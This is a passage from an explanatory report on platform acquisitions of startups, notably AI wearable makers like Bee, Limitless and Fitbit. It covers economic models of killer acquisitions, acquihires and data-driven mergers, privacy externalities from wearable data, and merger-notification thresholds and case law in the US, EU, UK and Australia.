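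A purchase might discourage other companies from competing even if the buyer had no wish to kill the product. Affeldt and Kesler (2021), in *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions*, studied apps that competed with those bought by big tech platforms from 2015 to 2019. The competing apps tended to innovate less after the purchases.

Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2023), in *How Do Top Acquirers Compare in Technology Mergers?*, used a different measure and found a more reassuring result. They compared the five platforms' acquisitions from 2010 to 2020 with those of three other groups of 25 leading buyers each, including large private equity firms. The platforms bought more technology companies per firm, and their targets were younger and more often consumer-facing, though not necessarily more data-intensive. After a platform first bought into a product category, entry by new buyers did not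 slow relative to similar categories.

This is evidence that a platform's purchase does not deter other large buyers. It does not show that new startups keep appearing or that the later buyers compete with the platform, because the categories are broader than the markets an authority would examine. Jin, who had previously worked at the FTC and Amazon, disclosed consulting work and shares involving companies in the sample. She and her colleagues state that none of these companies was connected to the research.

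Florian Ederer, one of the three economists behind the drug study, has since studied technology companies. In *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025) examined 1,190 startup purchases by the five platforms and the hardware companies Cisco, Intel and Qualcomm. They counted patent applications in each startup's field of technology before and after the purchase to see whether research in the field had slowed, but they did not track products.

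Patenting in a field usually rose before a purchase and kept rising if more purchases followed. If none followed, it declined relative to fields without any purchases. Other companies also cited the startups' patents more often after the sale, which suggests that the inventions spread. Ederer and colleagues conclude that most of the deals combined complementary technologies, though they do not rule out that some were made to shut a startup down.

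Their patent-based method reveals little about many consumer startups, because only 23% of the companies Amazon bought and 17% of those Facebook bought held any patents. A platform could also shut down a startup's product while research in the field flourished. The drug study compared what happened to projects under different kinds of owner, and nobody has yet done this for digital products. Researchers have therefore not shown that platforms commonly buy startups to shut them down, but their methods would miss many such cases.

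### Buying a team, and keeping it from rivals

Companies often defend shutting down a startup they bought by saying they wanted its staff. In 2010 Facebook bought Drop.io, a popular file-sharing service, promptly closed it and gave its chief executive a new job. Drop.io was not an obvious competitor to Facebook, but *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that such an acquihire can still do damage.

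In their model, two companies compete with each other, and a startup works in an unrelated market. The startup's team would fit some buyers well and others poorly, and each company knows only how well the team would fit its own business. One company gets the chance to buy the startup before the other. If either company buys the startup, the startup's own product ends.

Suppose two rival companies each earn 100 and the startup earns 10. A buyer that suits the startup's team well would raise its own profit to 130 and cut its rival's to 70, before counting the purchase price. A buyer that suits the team badly would raise its profit only to 105 and cut its rival's to 95. If the badly suited company pays 10 for the startup, it ends up with 95, less than the 100 it earns now. But suppose there is an even chance that its rival suits the team well and would buy the startup. If the company waits,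 it earns either 100 or 70, an average of 85, so it buys the startup. Together, the buyer and the startup earned 110 before the deal and earn 105 after it.

Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. It is harder to undo than hoarding technology, because a company can license a patent to a rival that would make better use of it but cannot license its employees. The employees may leave, however. Ederer and colleagues found that, on average, roughly half or more of a startup's employees had left the buyer within three years, depending on how the share was calculated.

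In the model by Benkert and colleagues, a ban on acquihires would not always help customers. If most potential buyers suit the team well, a ban mainly stops useful deals. If very few do, a badly suited company has little fear that a rival will buy the team, so only well-suited companies buy. A ban can help most between these extremes, when the threat from a rival is real but badly suited buyers are still common. Hoarding, or buying a team to keep it from rivals, also becomes less likely when companies bid at the same time, when the startup can bargain hard, or when the market has many competitors. Benkert and colleagues suggest that acquihires may deserve some scrutiny, but perhaps less than conventional mergers.

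These conditions fit some AI hardware deals better than others. Only a few large companies are competing to build the next AI device, which favours hoarding. But the model works best for a little-known team that one buyer finds before the others. That doesn't describe io well, since the whole industry knew Jony Ive before OpenAI bought it. Q.ai is closer because it worked in secret until Apple bought it, though nobody has shown that Apple wanted to keep Q.ai's staff from a rival.

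### Google's purchases and investments

Individual deals may matter less than the pattern they form. The *Big Tech Merger Tracker* from the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, lists 129 Amazon purchases over 28 years (last updated November 2026). In *Google's hidden empire*, Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025) count more than 250 purchases by Google, about twice as many, and report that the European Commission has reviewed only four since 2004. They also examine Google's investments, using PitchBook, a commercial database of private deals.

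Google has largely moved from buying companies to investing in them. It bought 39 companies in 2014 and three in 2024. Its yearly investments peaked at 743 in 2022 and then stayed above 600. The database lists 5,899 Google investments in total, compared with 2,246 for Microsoft, 1,096 for Amazon, 267 for Meta and 48 for Apple.

These figures count the startups Google has a relationship with but don't measure its control over them, so the word "empire" is an overstatement. More than half of Google's investments between 2015 and 2024 came from Google for Startups, a programme that often gives grants, advice or other support without taking shares. Blankertz and colleagues argue that Google still learns about new products early and can influence the startups' plans. They also believe the count is too low, because the database omits many startups that received only free cloud computing.

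Blankertz and colleagues also suggest that Google may have let a purchased product decline on purpose. After Google bought Fitbit, annual device sales fell from 10.8 million in 2020 to 6.6 million in 2023, and Google launched its own watch. They see this as support for earlier warnings about a killer acquisition, though neither declining nor ended products prove intent. The number of active Fitbit users fell far less, from 40.2 million to 38.5 million, so a buyer can sell far fewer devices and still keep most of the data stream.

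### Would stricter control discourage new startups?

A sale to a larger company is now the most common way for investors in a startup to get their money back, so they might fund fewer startups if authorities blocked more sales. Acquisitions can also benefit customers. Gautier and Lamesch describe a model by Massimo Motta and Martin Peitz in which a startup cannot raise the money to finish its product, so customers get the product only if a richer company buys the startup and completes the work.

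Cunningham and colleagues point out that the hope of a sale encourages founders to invent only if they get more than the startup was already worth. In the fitness-tracker example, suppose that inventing the device would cost 23. A founder who expected to stay independent would not invent it, since it would bring in only 20, but one who expected to sell for 25 would. The incumbent would then shelve the device, so customers would gain nothing from the invention.

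The prospect of a sale can also affect what founders build. If large companies pay most for products that threaten their own, founders may make close copies of existing products and neglect newer ideas. Cunningham and colleagues do not settle the overall effect on innovation, but they doubt that allowing killer acquisitions is the best way to encourage it.

Contrary to the argument for buyouts, Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue that purchases by platforms can create a "kill zone" by making startups less attractive to investors. As Jin and colleagues explain the reasoning, switching to a new service takes effort, so early adopters may wait if they expect a platform to buy the startup and offer its best features anyway. The startup then attracts fewer users and becomes worth less, even to a buyer, and investors put their money elsewhere.

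People who remember how quickly Humane's customers and Limitless' European customers lost their service may hesitate to buy a recording device from another startup. But Plaud's two million users suggest that a good independent product can still attract customers.

Kamepalli and his colleagues support their argument with changes in venture investment after major purchases by Facebook and Google. Affeldt and Kesler's finding that competing apps innovated less also supports it, though it concerns existing apps and not the funding of new ones. But Jin and colleagues found no slowdown in new buyers, and Ederer and colleagues found that patenting generally continued to rise. These results can all be true, because a platform's purchase may attract other buyers to a field and still discourage the small companies that compete most directly with the acquired startup.

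Startup sales are common because investors rely on them, but that does not establish how many startups would go without funding if authorities blocked a few sales. Investors could still sell to a company that does not already dominate the market. A rule against nearly all purchases by platforms would threaten funding more than closer review of purchases that remove a likely competitor.

### Which pattern fits Bee and Limitless?

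Bee looks like a complement to Amazon's products. Amazon had already discontinued its own health tracker, so Bee's wristband took little or no profit from an existing Amazon wearable. Bee's links to Alexa and Amazon's shop put it in the row of the worked example where the device adds to the incumbent's profit. Bee might have grown into a competitor to Alexa, but Amazon has kept developing it, so it is unlikely that Amazon bought Bee to shut it down.

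Bee's survival does not make the deal harmless. Gautier and Lamesch note that Instagram, WhatsApp and Waze also kept running under their new owners, and some critics still see those purchases as ways to remove a competitor.

Limitless is harder to classify. Under Gautier and Maitry's definitions, the Pendant is a product whose end the company announced, although existing owners in most countries kept the service. Its sales stopped quickly enough to meet the first of Bottan and Gautier's two tests for a suspicious deal. The second depends on what counts as a similar product. Meta sold no pendant, but it sold smart glasses with microphones and is planning glasses that would help wearers keep track of their day. Cunningham and colleagues counted a buyer's unfinished projects when looking for overlap, and by that standard Limitless and Meta may well have overlapped.

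Meta seems more likely to have bought Limitless for its technology and staff than to shut it down. It then began developing a pendant from Limitless' work, which a company trying to keep pendants off the market would have little reason to do. Closing Rewind, Limitless' computer app, protected no Meta product, since Meta sells nothing like it, but it did free the team for other work.

Meta could have wanted Limitless's team and also welcomed the loss of a competitor. Its internal documents might show which mattered more, but an authority would not need to decide this, because the legal tests concern a deal's effect, not its motive. If Limitless could have continued on its own, as Plaud has, Meta's pendant will have one fewer independent competitor when it launches.

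## How adding intimate data to a platform can affect competition

A platform can keep a startup's product going, as Amazon has done with Bee, and still weaken competition if the startup's data gives it an advantage that other companies cannot match. Whether that happens depends largely on how the new data fits with the data the platform already has.

### Complementary and substitutable data

Suppose a platform earns 4 per user from its own data, such as searches and purchases, mostly by selling advertising. A company with only a wearable's data would earn 2 per user. The two data sets are complements if they earn more together than the 6 they would earn separately. A record of poor sleep, for example, might mean little to an advertiser until the same person searches for a mattress. If the combined data earns 9, adding the wearable's data raises the platform's earnings by 5 per user, so the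 data is worth 5 to the platform but only 2 to a company with no other data.

The platform's and the wearable's data sets are substitutes if they earn less together than the sum of what each would earn alone. For example, a platform that knows from someone's purchases that she has taken up running learns little more from her step count. If the platform's data earns 4 alone and the two data sets earn 5 together, the wearable's data adds only 1, less than it would earn alone.

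| | Complements (9 together) | Substitutes (5 together) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the wearable's data to the platform | 9 − 4 = 5 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Value to a buyer with no other data | 2 | 2 |
| Who would pay more for the data | The platform | The other buyer |
| Discount per device that the data could pay for | 5 for the platform, 2 for an independent maker | 1 for the platform, 2 for an independent maker |
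| Can rivals match the platform's discount? | Only if they have similar data or can sell theirs to someone who does | Yes |

When the two sets of data are complements, the platform buys the device maker. If no other bidder has similar data, the platform only has to pay slightly more than 2 per user for data worth 5. It can then sell a device that costs 50 to make for as little as 45 and still break even, while an independent maker would lose money below 48. Customers benefit from the low price at first, but a competitor with an equally good device may lose them because it has no advertising business.

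When the wearable's data substitutes for data the platform already has, the data alone gives the platform little reason to buy. It might still want the technology or the staff, or to keep the data from a rival. Suppose a competing advertising company could use the wearable's data to cut the platform's earnings from 4 to 2. The platform would earn 5 if it bought the data and 2 if the rival did, so it would pay up to 3, more than the rival's maximum of 2. An authority therefore cannot dismiss a deal just because the data would add little to what the platform knows.

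### A model of a deal like Google–Fitbit

*Data-Driven Mergers and Personalization* (Chen, Choe and colleagues, 2020) models how a data-driven merger affects prices. In the model, two companies sell wearables and two sell a service that can use wearable data, such as digital health care. One wearable maker merges with one health company, and the other two companies stay independent.

In each market, customers' tastes vary evenly along a line of length 1, with a company at each end. The closer customers are to a company, the better its standard product suits them. Each customer has the same position in both markets, so when the merged company sells someone a wearable, it learns exactly what that person wants from health care. It can then tailor its health service and price to that person, while its health competitor has to charge everyone the same price. Customers do not foresee this when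 they buy the wearable.

The outcome depends on how much extra benefit customers get from using the wearable and the tailored service together. Chen and colleagues measure this benefit in the same units as prices, and each health company charges 1 before the merger.

| Extra benefit | What the merged company does | Wearable customers | Health customers as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1.62 | Cuts the wearable's price and still competes for some health customers it has no data on | Gain | Gain |
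| About 1.62 to 2 | Sells the wearable below cost and serves only health customers whose data it has | Gain | Lose |
| Above 2 | Takes over both markets | Gain at first, but lose if the competitors leave | Lose |

The merger affects customers differently, which the totals don't show. If the extra benefit is 1, the model's formulas imply that the merged company cuts its wearable's price from 1.50 to 0.82, and the health competitor cuts its price from 1 to 0.64. But a customer at the merged company's end of the line now pays the merged company 2.64 for health care instead of 1. After counting the extra benefit of 1, she is 0.64 worse off in the health market. She saves 0.68 on the wearable, so she is only slightly better off overall. A customer halfway along the line gains 0.36 in the health market, because she could easily switch to the competitor and the merged company has to make her a better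 offer.

Companies often argue that a merger will make them more efficient and that customers will share the gain through lower prices. Chen and colleagues doubt this argument for data-driven mergers. In their model, the wearable gets cheaper because the merged company wants more data, and personalised prices let it keep much of the gain in the health market. A larger extra benefit also makes the merged company more likely to take over both markets, so the benefit that companies cite to defend the deal is also a reason for concern.

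Chen and colleagues also tested remedies. If the merged company has to share its data with the health competitor, the extra benefit needed for it to take over both markets rises from 2 to 5. Health customers gain, but wearable customers lose part of their discount because the company funded it through its exclusive use of the data. A ban on selling the wearable below cost also prevents the takeover and raises the wearable's price.

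Nobody has measured the extra benefit for a real device, so the model cannot be used to tell which row of the table describes Google–Fitbit. The model also makes the strong assumption that a wearable reveals exactly what someone wants from health care. When Chen and colleagues relax this assumption, the merged company is less likely to take over both markets. They add that a second merger could restore competition, for example if Apple also expanded into digital health.

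### Could the data change hands without a merger?

A wearable maker that stays independent might sell its data, or its customers might agree to share their data with another service. *Data-Driven Mergers* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2023) shows that this possibility can reverse a merger's effect. In the paper's model, one company has a monopoly in the market where it collects data, and two companies compete in a second market where the data is useful. The collector attracts more customers, and so gets more data, by charging less or offering a better product.

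The effect also depends on how companies use the data. Some uses lead a company to offer customers a better deal, as when it improves a product. Others help it get more out of customers, for example by targeting advertisements or charging each person as much as they will pay.

| | Data leads to better offers | Data helps extract more from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies cannot trade the data without merging | Customers gain in both markets | Customers gain where the data is collected and lose where it is used |
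| Companies can trade the data without merging | Customers lose in both markets | Customers gain where the data is collected and lose where it is used |

If firms cannot trade data, an independent collector earns nothing from its data in the second market. After a merger, it can profit from the data there, so it cuts its price to attract more customers. Its merger partner also uses the data to improve its own product.

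A merger hurts customers if the companies could have traded the data instead, because an independent seller has a stronger reason to collect it. Suppose the two companies in the second market each earn 0.50. If one gets data that improves its product by 1 unit, its profit in the model rises to 0.89 and its competitor's falls to 0.22. Each would therefore pay up to 0.67, the difference between those profits, to be the one that gets the data. A merged company gains only 0.39 from the same data, because its profit in that market rises from 0.50 to 0.89. It has less reason to collect data, so it charges its customers more, and the product that uses the data improves less.

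De Cornière and Taylor give the supposed benefit of a merger less weight if privacy law prevents the companies from trading the data, because the deal may be a way around the law. They view the merger more favourably if the obstacle is practical, such as a seller's fear that the buyer would leak the data.

De Cornière and Taylor's model may understate the harm from recording devices. It assumes that a company gathers more data by winning more customers, but a company that makes wristbands can also record more of each customer's day. They acknowledge that this kind of collection could make customers in the first market worse off. If the company also used the data to extract more from people, those people would lose in both markets. Customers who foresee that a company will use their data against them can still end up better off, because the company has to offer them something in return, but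 bystanders get no such offer.

The test can be hard to apply to deals like Amazon's purchase of Bee. Bee's app already connects to email and calendar services, so customers can move personal data between companies without a merger. Bee might have been able to link to Amazon's shop while it was independent, in which case the deal was not necessary for better shopping recommendations. Amazon might argue, however, that it would not have built the link for a company it did not own.

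In an interview reported in PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative*, de Cornière advised authorities not to argue that a company will both exclude its rivals and exploit its customers. A company that uses data to exploit people makes its product less attractive, which should help its rivals. This is a useful check on a case about a single market, but in the model by Chen and colleagues, the merged company can exclude rivals and exploit customers across two markets by winning customers with a cheap wearable and charging many of them more for health care.

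### The argument over Fitbit's health data

*Google/Fitbit will monetise health data and harm consumers*, a 2020 paper by Bourreau, Caffarra and 15 other economists, urged the European Commission to block Google's purchase of Fitbit, which it was then reviewing. The economists argued that Google wanted the wearable mainly as a source of health data to combine with its other data about people. They expected the greatest harm in health care, insurance and possibly employment, rather than in advertising.

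To illustrate their insurance argument, suppose half of an insurer's customers will each cost it 50 a year and the other half 150. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone 100. Google works out which customers are cheaper to insure and offers them cover at 95. Those customers save 5 each, and Google makes 45 on each. The insurer is left with only the customers who cost 150, so it has to charge them 150 or stop covering them.

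If many companies had the same data, they would compete for the cheaper customers and push the price those customers pay down towards 50. Bourreau and colleagues therefore stress that Google was already dominant in data about people's lives outside health. Even with competition, the other half of the customers would still pay 150.

Bourreau and colleagues also feared that Google would make rival wearables work less well with its Android phone system, or demand rivals' health data in return for access to it. They had no direct evidence of such plans and asked the authorities to look for it in Google's internal documents. None of the economists was working for a party to the case. However, some had advised other technology companies, and Caffarra's consulting firm had a client that opposed the deal.

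The campaign group Privacy International (2020) argued that Fitbit's data would strengthen Google in search and advertising. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, warned in *Google-Fitbit merger* (2020) that Google could use the data to make it harder for other companies to launch new products.

After the Commission cleared the deal with conditions, its chief competition economist, Régibeau (2021), replied in *Why I agree with the Google-Fitbit decision*. He wrote in a personal capacity but was defending his own institution's decision. He had found no evidence that Fitbit's data became more valuable when combined with Google's, or that it would improve ad targeting. He noted that health data was not scarce, that nobody was buying data like Fitbit's, and that Google would have entered the wearables business without Fitbit, only later.

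Régibeau questioned whether more detailed health information is harmful, since it can improve diagnosis and let people who exercise pay less for insurance. He argued that a society that objects to insurers using such information should ban the practice for every company, because blocking one merger would stop only Google.

His point about regulation is strong for the customers who pay 150 in the example, because a ban on using health data to set prices would protect them from every insurer, which blocking the merger would not do. His point is weaker for the 45 that Google keeps, which comes from having data its competitors lack.

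The lack of buyers for Fitbit's data is also weak evidence that the data had little value. If a data set is worth 5 to one platform and 2 to everyone else, few companies will bid for it, and privacy law may prevent its sale altogether. But Régibeau was right that his opponents had not measured the gain from combining the data. Their case depended on that gain, and an authority must prove harm to prohibit a merger.

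### What one person's data reveals about others

A company can use a device's data to infer facts about people the device never recorded. From fitness tracker data, for example, it can learn to guess the health of people who do not wear a tracker.

If Google knows the sleep and pulse of some Fitbit users, as well as what they search for and where they go, it can look for patterns that link the two kinds of data, such as searches that tend to accompany poor sleep. It can apply these patterns to people whose searches it knows but whose sleep it has never measured. Bourreau and colleagues argue that data from even a subset of Fitbit users would be enough to make predictions about billions of others. The accuracy of such predictions is an open question.

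When one person shares data, it can reveal information about people who had no part in that choice. Economists call this a data externality, and it lowers the price people will accept for their own data. Suppose Maria values the privacy of a health condition at $10. Other people's data already lets a company guess the condition fairly well from her shopping, so she has already lost $8 of that value. Refusing to share her own data now protects only the remaining $2, so she will sell it for anything above $2. If everyone is in Maria's position, the company can buy everyone's data for little more than $2 each, although each person loses privacy worth $10.

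Maria's data also improves the company's guesses about other people, and she has no reason to include their loss in the price she asks. The data is therefore underpriced when people consent individually, even if every customer reads and understands the terms.

Sharing data can also help others. A tracker that has learned the early signs of an infection from thousands of volunteers can warn someone who contributed no data. People may share too little because they don't count this benefit to others. How the company uses the data determines whether sharing it helps or harms other people.

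A data externality can favour a large platform over a startup, because a company can apply patterns learned from device wearers only to people it has other data about. Suppose a platform has 100 users, 10 of whom wear the device. If each wearer's data adds 5 units of value, the platform gains 50. If the patterns also add 1 unit for each of the other 90 users, it gains another 90. An independent device maker can't gain that 90 because it has no data about those people. The number of wearers can therefore badly understate what the purchase is worth to a platform.

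### Advertisers' bids after voice commands to Alexa

*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) measured what advertisers will pay when they may know more about someone from a device at home. The researchers created ten imaginary customers, each with a new Amazon account and an Echo smart speaker. They gave nine of the customers a particular interest, such as fashion, pets or dating. For each of the nine, they installed the 50 most-reviewed Alexa apps in that category and played computer-generated voice commands to the speaker. They installed no apps for the tenth customer, who was the control.

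The researchers then visited 200 websites while logged in to each account. Advertisers on these sites bid for ad space in auctions that run partly in the visitor's browser, so the researchers could read the bids. They collected bids 6 times after installing the apps and 25 times after using them.

Installing the apps made no clear difference to the bids. After the voice commands, six of the nine customers received significantly higher bids than the control, with medians three to five times as high. The best-known result, a rise of as much as 30-fold, compares the highest bids for the health and fitness customer with the control's average. Overall, the bids for this customer were not significantly higher than the control's.

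Amazon's records confirmed part of the explanation. The researchers requested the data held on each account and found that Amazon had inferred advertising interests for three of the customers, including fashion for the fashion customer. Amazon had not clearly disclosed this use of Alexa data, and it updated its privacy pages after the researchers made their findings public.

The researchers also found 41 advertising companies that matched their records of web users with Amazon's. These partners' median bids were higher than other advertisers' for six of the nine customers, possibly because the partners had better information. Alexa data cannot explain the whole difference, however, because the partners' average bid was also about three times as high for the control, which had never spoken to Alexa.

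The audit is good evidence that what people say to a device at home can change what advertisers pay to reach them elsewhere. It is less informative about a merger because the researchers deliberately used new accounts with no other history. They measured the value of voice data when the platform has almost no other information about the user, which corresponds to the 2 in the worked example. Amazon already has years of purchase records for many real customers, and for them the same commands might add a great deal or almost nothing.

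The audit used only one account per interest, so a quirk of a single account could have affected a result. It measured bids, not sales. Short commands also contain far less information than the day-long conversations that Bee transcribes.

### AI models trained on wearable data

Companies can also use wearable data to train AI. *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google researchers, describes a family of models trained on 59.7 million hours of data from more than 103,000 people in 127 countries. The data came from Fitbit and Pixel Watch devices over two months in 2024, and the participants had consented to the research.

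For each person and day, the models received 26 measurements a minute, including pulse, movement and skin temperature. Such data rarely comes with a description, so the researchers created software to write the descriptions. These covered averages, trends and events, such as a bike ride or a mood that the user had logged. The models learned to match each day's measurements with the right description and to write new descriptions.

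| Task | People whose data was used in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise 20 activities without further training | 10,013 in the full activity data set | 31% accuracy averaged across activities, against 5% by chance |
| Find the right description of a day among 5,000 | 975 in the full retrieval data set | Correct 98.2% of the time |
| Tell people who report anxiety from people who do not, after further training | 1,979 in the full health data set | Score of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect |

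The matching result is less surprising than it looks, because the software had generated the descriptions from the same measurements and their accompanying logs. The anxiety result is more relevant to privacy, because the model found some signs of a mental health condition in wrist readings, though not enough to reliably identify who has it. Zhang and colleagues state that SensorLM is not a diagnostic tool.

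Activity recognition improved as the researchers added data, but for some of the models the gains shrank beyond 12 million hours, about a fifth of the total. Participants contributed 24 days each on average, so roughly 21,000 people could supply 12 million hours. A medium-sized device maker could collect that much in a month, which suggests that the volume of Fitbit's data may not be a great barrier to competitors, at least for recognising common activities. Detecting rare illnesses would probably require data from many more people, and detecting slow changes in health would require much longer records.

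Diminishing returns also weaken a common argument about dominance, that more users bring more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. This cycle weakens once extra data stops improving the product. In the PYMNTS interview, Taylor added that the cycle can also break if a company uses the data mainly to extract more from its users.

However, even when more of one kind of data adds little, adding another kind may still be valuable. After ten thousand hours of someone's pulse readings, another hour may add almost nothing, but that person's calendar might explain why her pulse rises every Monday. Zhang and colleagues trained SensorLM on sensor readings and a few logged events, without searches, purchases or location history, so their results cannot show whether Fitbit's data and Google's other data are complements or substitutes.

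Researchers have only begun to test such combinations. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) notes that work on models like SensorLM has not addressed whether people's own words about their feelings add anything that sensors miss. It examines this using students' answers, typically three words long, to an open question about how they felt. A platform that owns a recording wristband could run a similar test on whole conversations.

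Finding out whether the combined figure is nearer 9 or 5 would require comparing predictions or advertising revenue for the same people using the platform's data alone, the wearable's data alone, and both together. Outside researchers rarely have access to all three. A platform could run the comparison on consenting users, and an authority reviewing a purchase could ask whether the platform has already done so.

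## Which acquisitions reach a competition authority

An authority can ask for that comparison only if it reviews the purchase. Most notification thresholds rely on turnover, meaning a company's sales in its last financial year. Turnover is a poor guide to the importance of a startup that has sold a recording wristband for a few months at close to cost, though it is a fair guide for a supermarket chain. If the startup has never sold its users' data, its turnover includes none of that data's value.

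In 2014, Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion. WhatsApp had hundreds of millions of users but very little revenue, so the deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds. The European Commission examined it only because three member states had the power to review it and Facebook preferred a single review.

### The thresholds

Some countries now consider the price of a deal, as well as the companies' sales, when deciding whether to review it. The UK also makes certain large buyers report their purchases even if the startup sells very little.

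| Jurisdiction | Which deals qualify | What the companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Value above $133.9 million, if the companies are also large enough; above $535.5 million, companies of any size | File and wait 30 days |
| EU | Combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two companies with more than €250 million each in the EU (or a lower alternative test) | File and wait for the Commission's decision |
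| Germany | Value above €400 million and substantial operations in Germany, besides the ordinary turnover test | File and wait, one month in the first phase |
| Austria | Value above €200 million and significant activity in Austria, besides the ordinary turnover test | File and wait, four weeks in the first phase |
| United Kingdom | Startup's UK turnover above £100 million, or tests based on market share | Nothing in most cases; designated firms must report deals worth £25 million or more |
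| Australia | Combined Australian turnover of at least A$200 million, and either A$50 million in Australian sales for the startup or a worldwide deal value of A$250 million | File and wait, up to 30 working days in the first phase |

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act sets the American filing requirement, and the FTC adjusts its dollar thresholds every year. The minimum deal value rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million in February 2026, according to Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026). For deals between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, companies must file only if one has sales or assets of at least $26.8 million and the other is about ten times that size, according to Mondaq's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds in 2026 Annual Update*. A platform could therefore pay $300 million for a startup with $10 million in sales and $15 million in assets without filing.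 The rules also exempt many purchases of foreign companies that have few sales or assets in the United States.

In the United States, the FTC and the Justice Department can challenge an acquisition of any size, even after it closes. But they have to learn of the deal first, and by then the buyer may have moved the startup's staff and linked the startup's customer accounts to its own.

The EU thresholds count only turnover. Global Competition Review's *EU Merger control Overview* says that at least two of the companies must each have €250 million in EU sales. The platform meets this easily, but the startup has to meet it too. An alternative test lowers the figure to €100 million and adds conditions on sales in at least three member states. Few makers of AI wearables come near either figure. Plaud might, if it meets its forecast of $500 million in worldwide sales for 2026.

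Germany and Austria added their deal-value tests in 2017, partly in response to the WhatsApp acquisition. Besides a high price, the tests require the startup to be active in the country. If its product is free, the authorities can look at how many users it has there. If it has no product yet, they can look at where it does its research.

In the UK, filing is voluntary, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate on its own initiative. Since January 2025 it has been able to examine a purchase by any company that has at least a third of some UK market and more than £350 million in UK turnover, provided the startup has a link to the UK. The two companies don't have to be competitors, so the test can cover most purchases of device startups by platforms.

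Britain also has a counterpart to the EU's gatekeepers, called firms with "strategic market status". They must report any purchase of a substantial stake worth at least £25 million in a company linked to the UK, then wait five working days after the CMA accepts the report before completing the deal. The CMA can use that time to decide whether to investigate, though it is too short for the investigation itself. The CMA first designated Google and Apple in October 2025.

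Notification was voluntary in Australia until 1 January 2026, when companies became required to notify deals above certain thresholds and wait for clearance. A deal must be notified if the buyer's Australian turnover is at least A$500 million and the startup's Australian sales are at least A$10 million. The authority also adds up a buyer's purchases of similar businesses over three years, so a company can't avoid review by buying several small competitors one at a time.

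### The FTC's count of unreported deals

In February 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to hand over details of acquisitions they had made from 2010 to 2019 and not reported to it. It used a power to demand information for research, which did not require it to suspect the companies of breaking the law. Its staff presented the results in September 2021.

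The study focused on 616 transactions worth at least $1 million each, excluding hiring deals and patent purchases. The number of transactions per year ranged from 43 in 2012 to 79 in 2014. About 65% were worth between $1 million and $25 million. More than half of the startups for which the buyer reported the number of full-time, non-sales employees had ten or fewer. At least 39% of the startups whose age was available were less than five years old.

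Of the 616 unreported deals, 94 were above the price threshold, so the threshold cannot explain every unreported deal. A deal above the threshold can still qualify for an exemption, so these 94 are not evidence that the buyers broke the law.

Whether a deal crosses the threshold can also depend on how the parties count the price. More than 79% of the deals included deferred or conditional payments to founders and key employees. Adding those payments to the purchase price would have taken nine more deals over the threshold, and adding debts that the buyer took on would have done the same for three. Most of these technology deals were far from the threshold, unlike the drug deals that Cunningham and colleagues found bunched just below it. Over 75% of the deals also barred founders and key employees from competing with the buyer.

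Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the platforms had been able to buy startups, patents and whole teams "largely outside of our purview". In *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, Slaughter (2021) treated the study as a response to a wider problem. She said the agency does not always know about the transactions it should, and that this often harms enforcement.

The FTC's study supports the claim that many deals went unreported, but not that any particular deal should have been stopped, because the agency sorted deals by size, structure and type of technology and did not assess their effect on competition. According to Hogan Lovells' *Scope of the FTC's study on non-HSR reported acquisitions*, the agency published the findings in anonymous form, so nobody outside it can use them to check what happened to a product after a deal. Devices and the software that runs on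 them formed one of the largest categories, but the totals do not separate a company that held a million users' sleep records from one that had designed a new screen. The study period also ended before the current recording wearables existed.

### Illumina–Grail and the referral route

Under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, a member state can ask the Commission to examine a deal that falls below the EU's thresholds. For years the Commission discouraged such requests from states that had no power to review the deal themselves. In March 2021 it began to invite them, mainly so that it could review purchases of promising companies with little turnover.

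The first test was the plan by Illumina, the leading maker of gene-sequencing machines, to buy Grail, the developer of a blood test for early signs of cancer. Grail had no revenue in Europe, as Eubelius' *Illumina/GRAIL* notes, so the deal met neither the EU's thresholds nor those of any member state that might have reviewed it. France asked the Commission to take the case, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined the request, according to the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2024). The Commission accepted in April 2021 and later blocked the deal. In the meantime, it took on three more deals that the companies did not have to notify in any member state, according to Mondaq.

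The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's approach in 2022, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 3 September 2024. It held that the Commission may not encourage or accept a referral from a national authority that has no power to examine the deal under its own law (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024)). The judgment concerned who may review a deal and whether companies can tell in advance who that will be, not whether the merger was harmful.

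A member state that does have the power to review a deal can still refer it, so attention moved to national call-in powers. Italy's competition authority has had one since 2022. It can demand notification of a deal below the national thresholds if it sees a real risk to competition in Italy, no more than six months have passed since closing, and the companies meet one of several size tests. One test is combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion, which any purchase by a large platform meets. Other countries with call-in powers include Denmark, Ireland and Sweden.

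Italy used its power in 2024 on the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides AI chips among tasks. It then referred the deal to the Commission, which cleared it without conditions. Nvidia challenged the referral in the EU courts. *A new approach to competition policy* says that if the Commission lost, Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, would have to seek new legislation or leave most such deals to national authorities.

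The Court of Justice ruled in *Towercast* (2023) that national authorities can also examine an unreported merger as a possible abuse of a dominant position. They can do this after the deal closes, but only if the buyer was already dominant in the market concerned. Amazon's strength in online shopping, for example, would not by itself make it dominant in recording wristbands.

### What gatekeepers must tell the Commission

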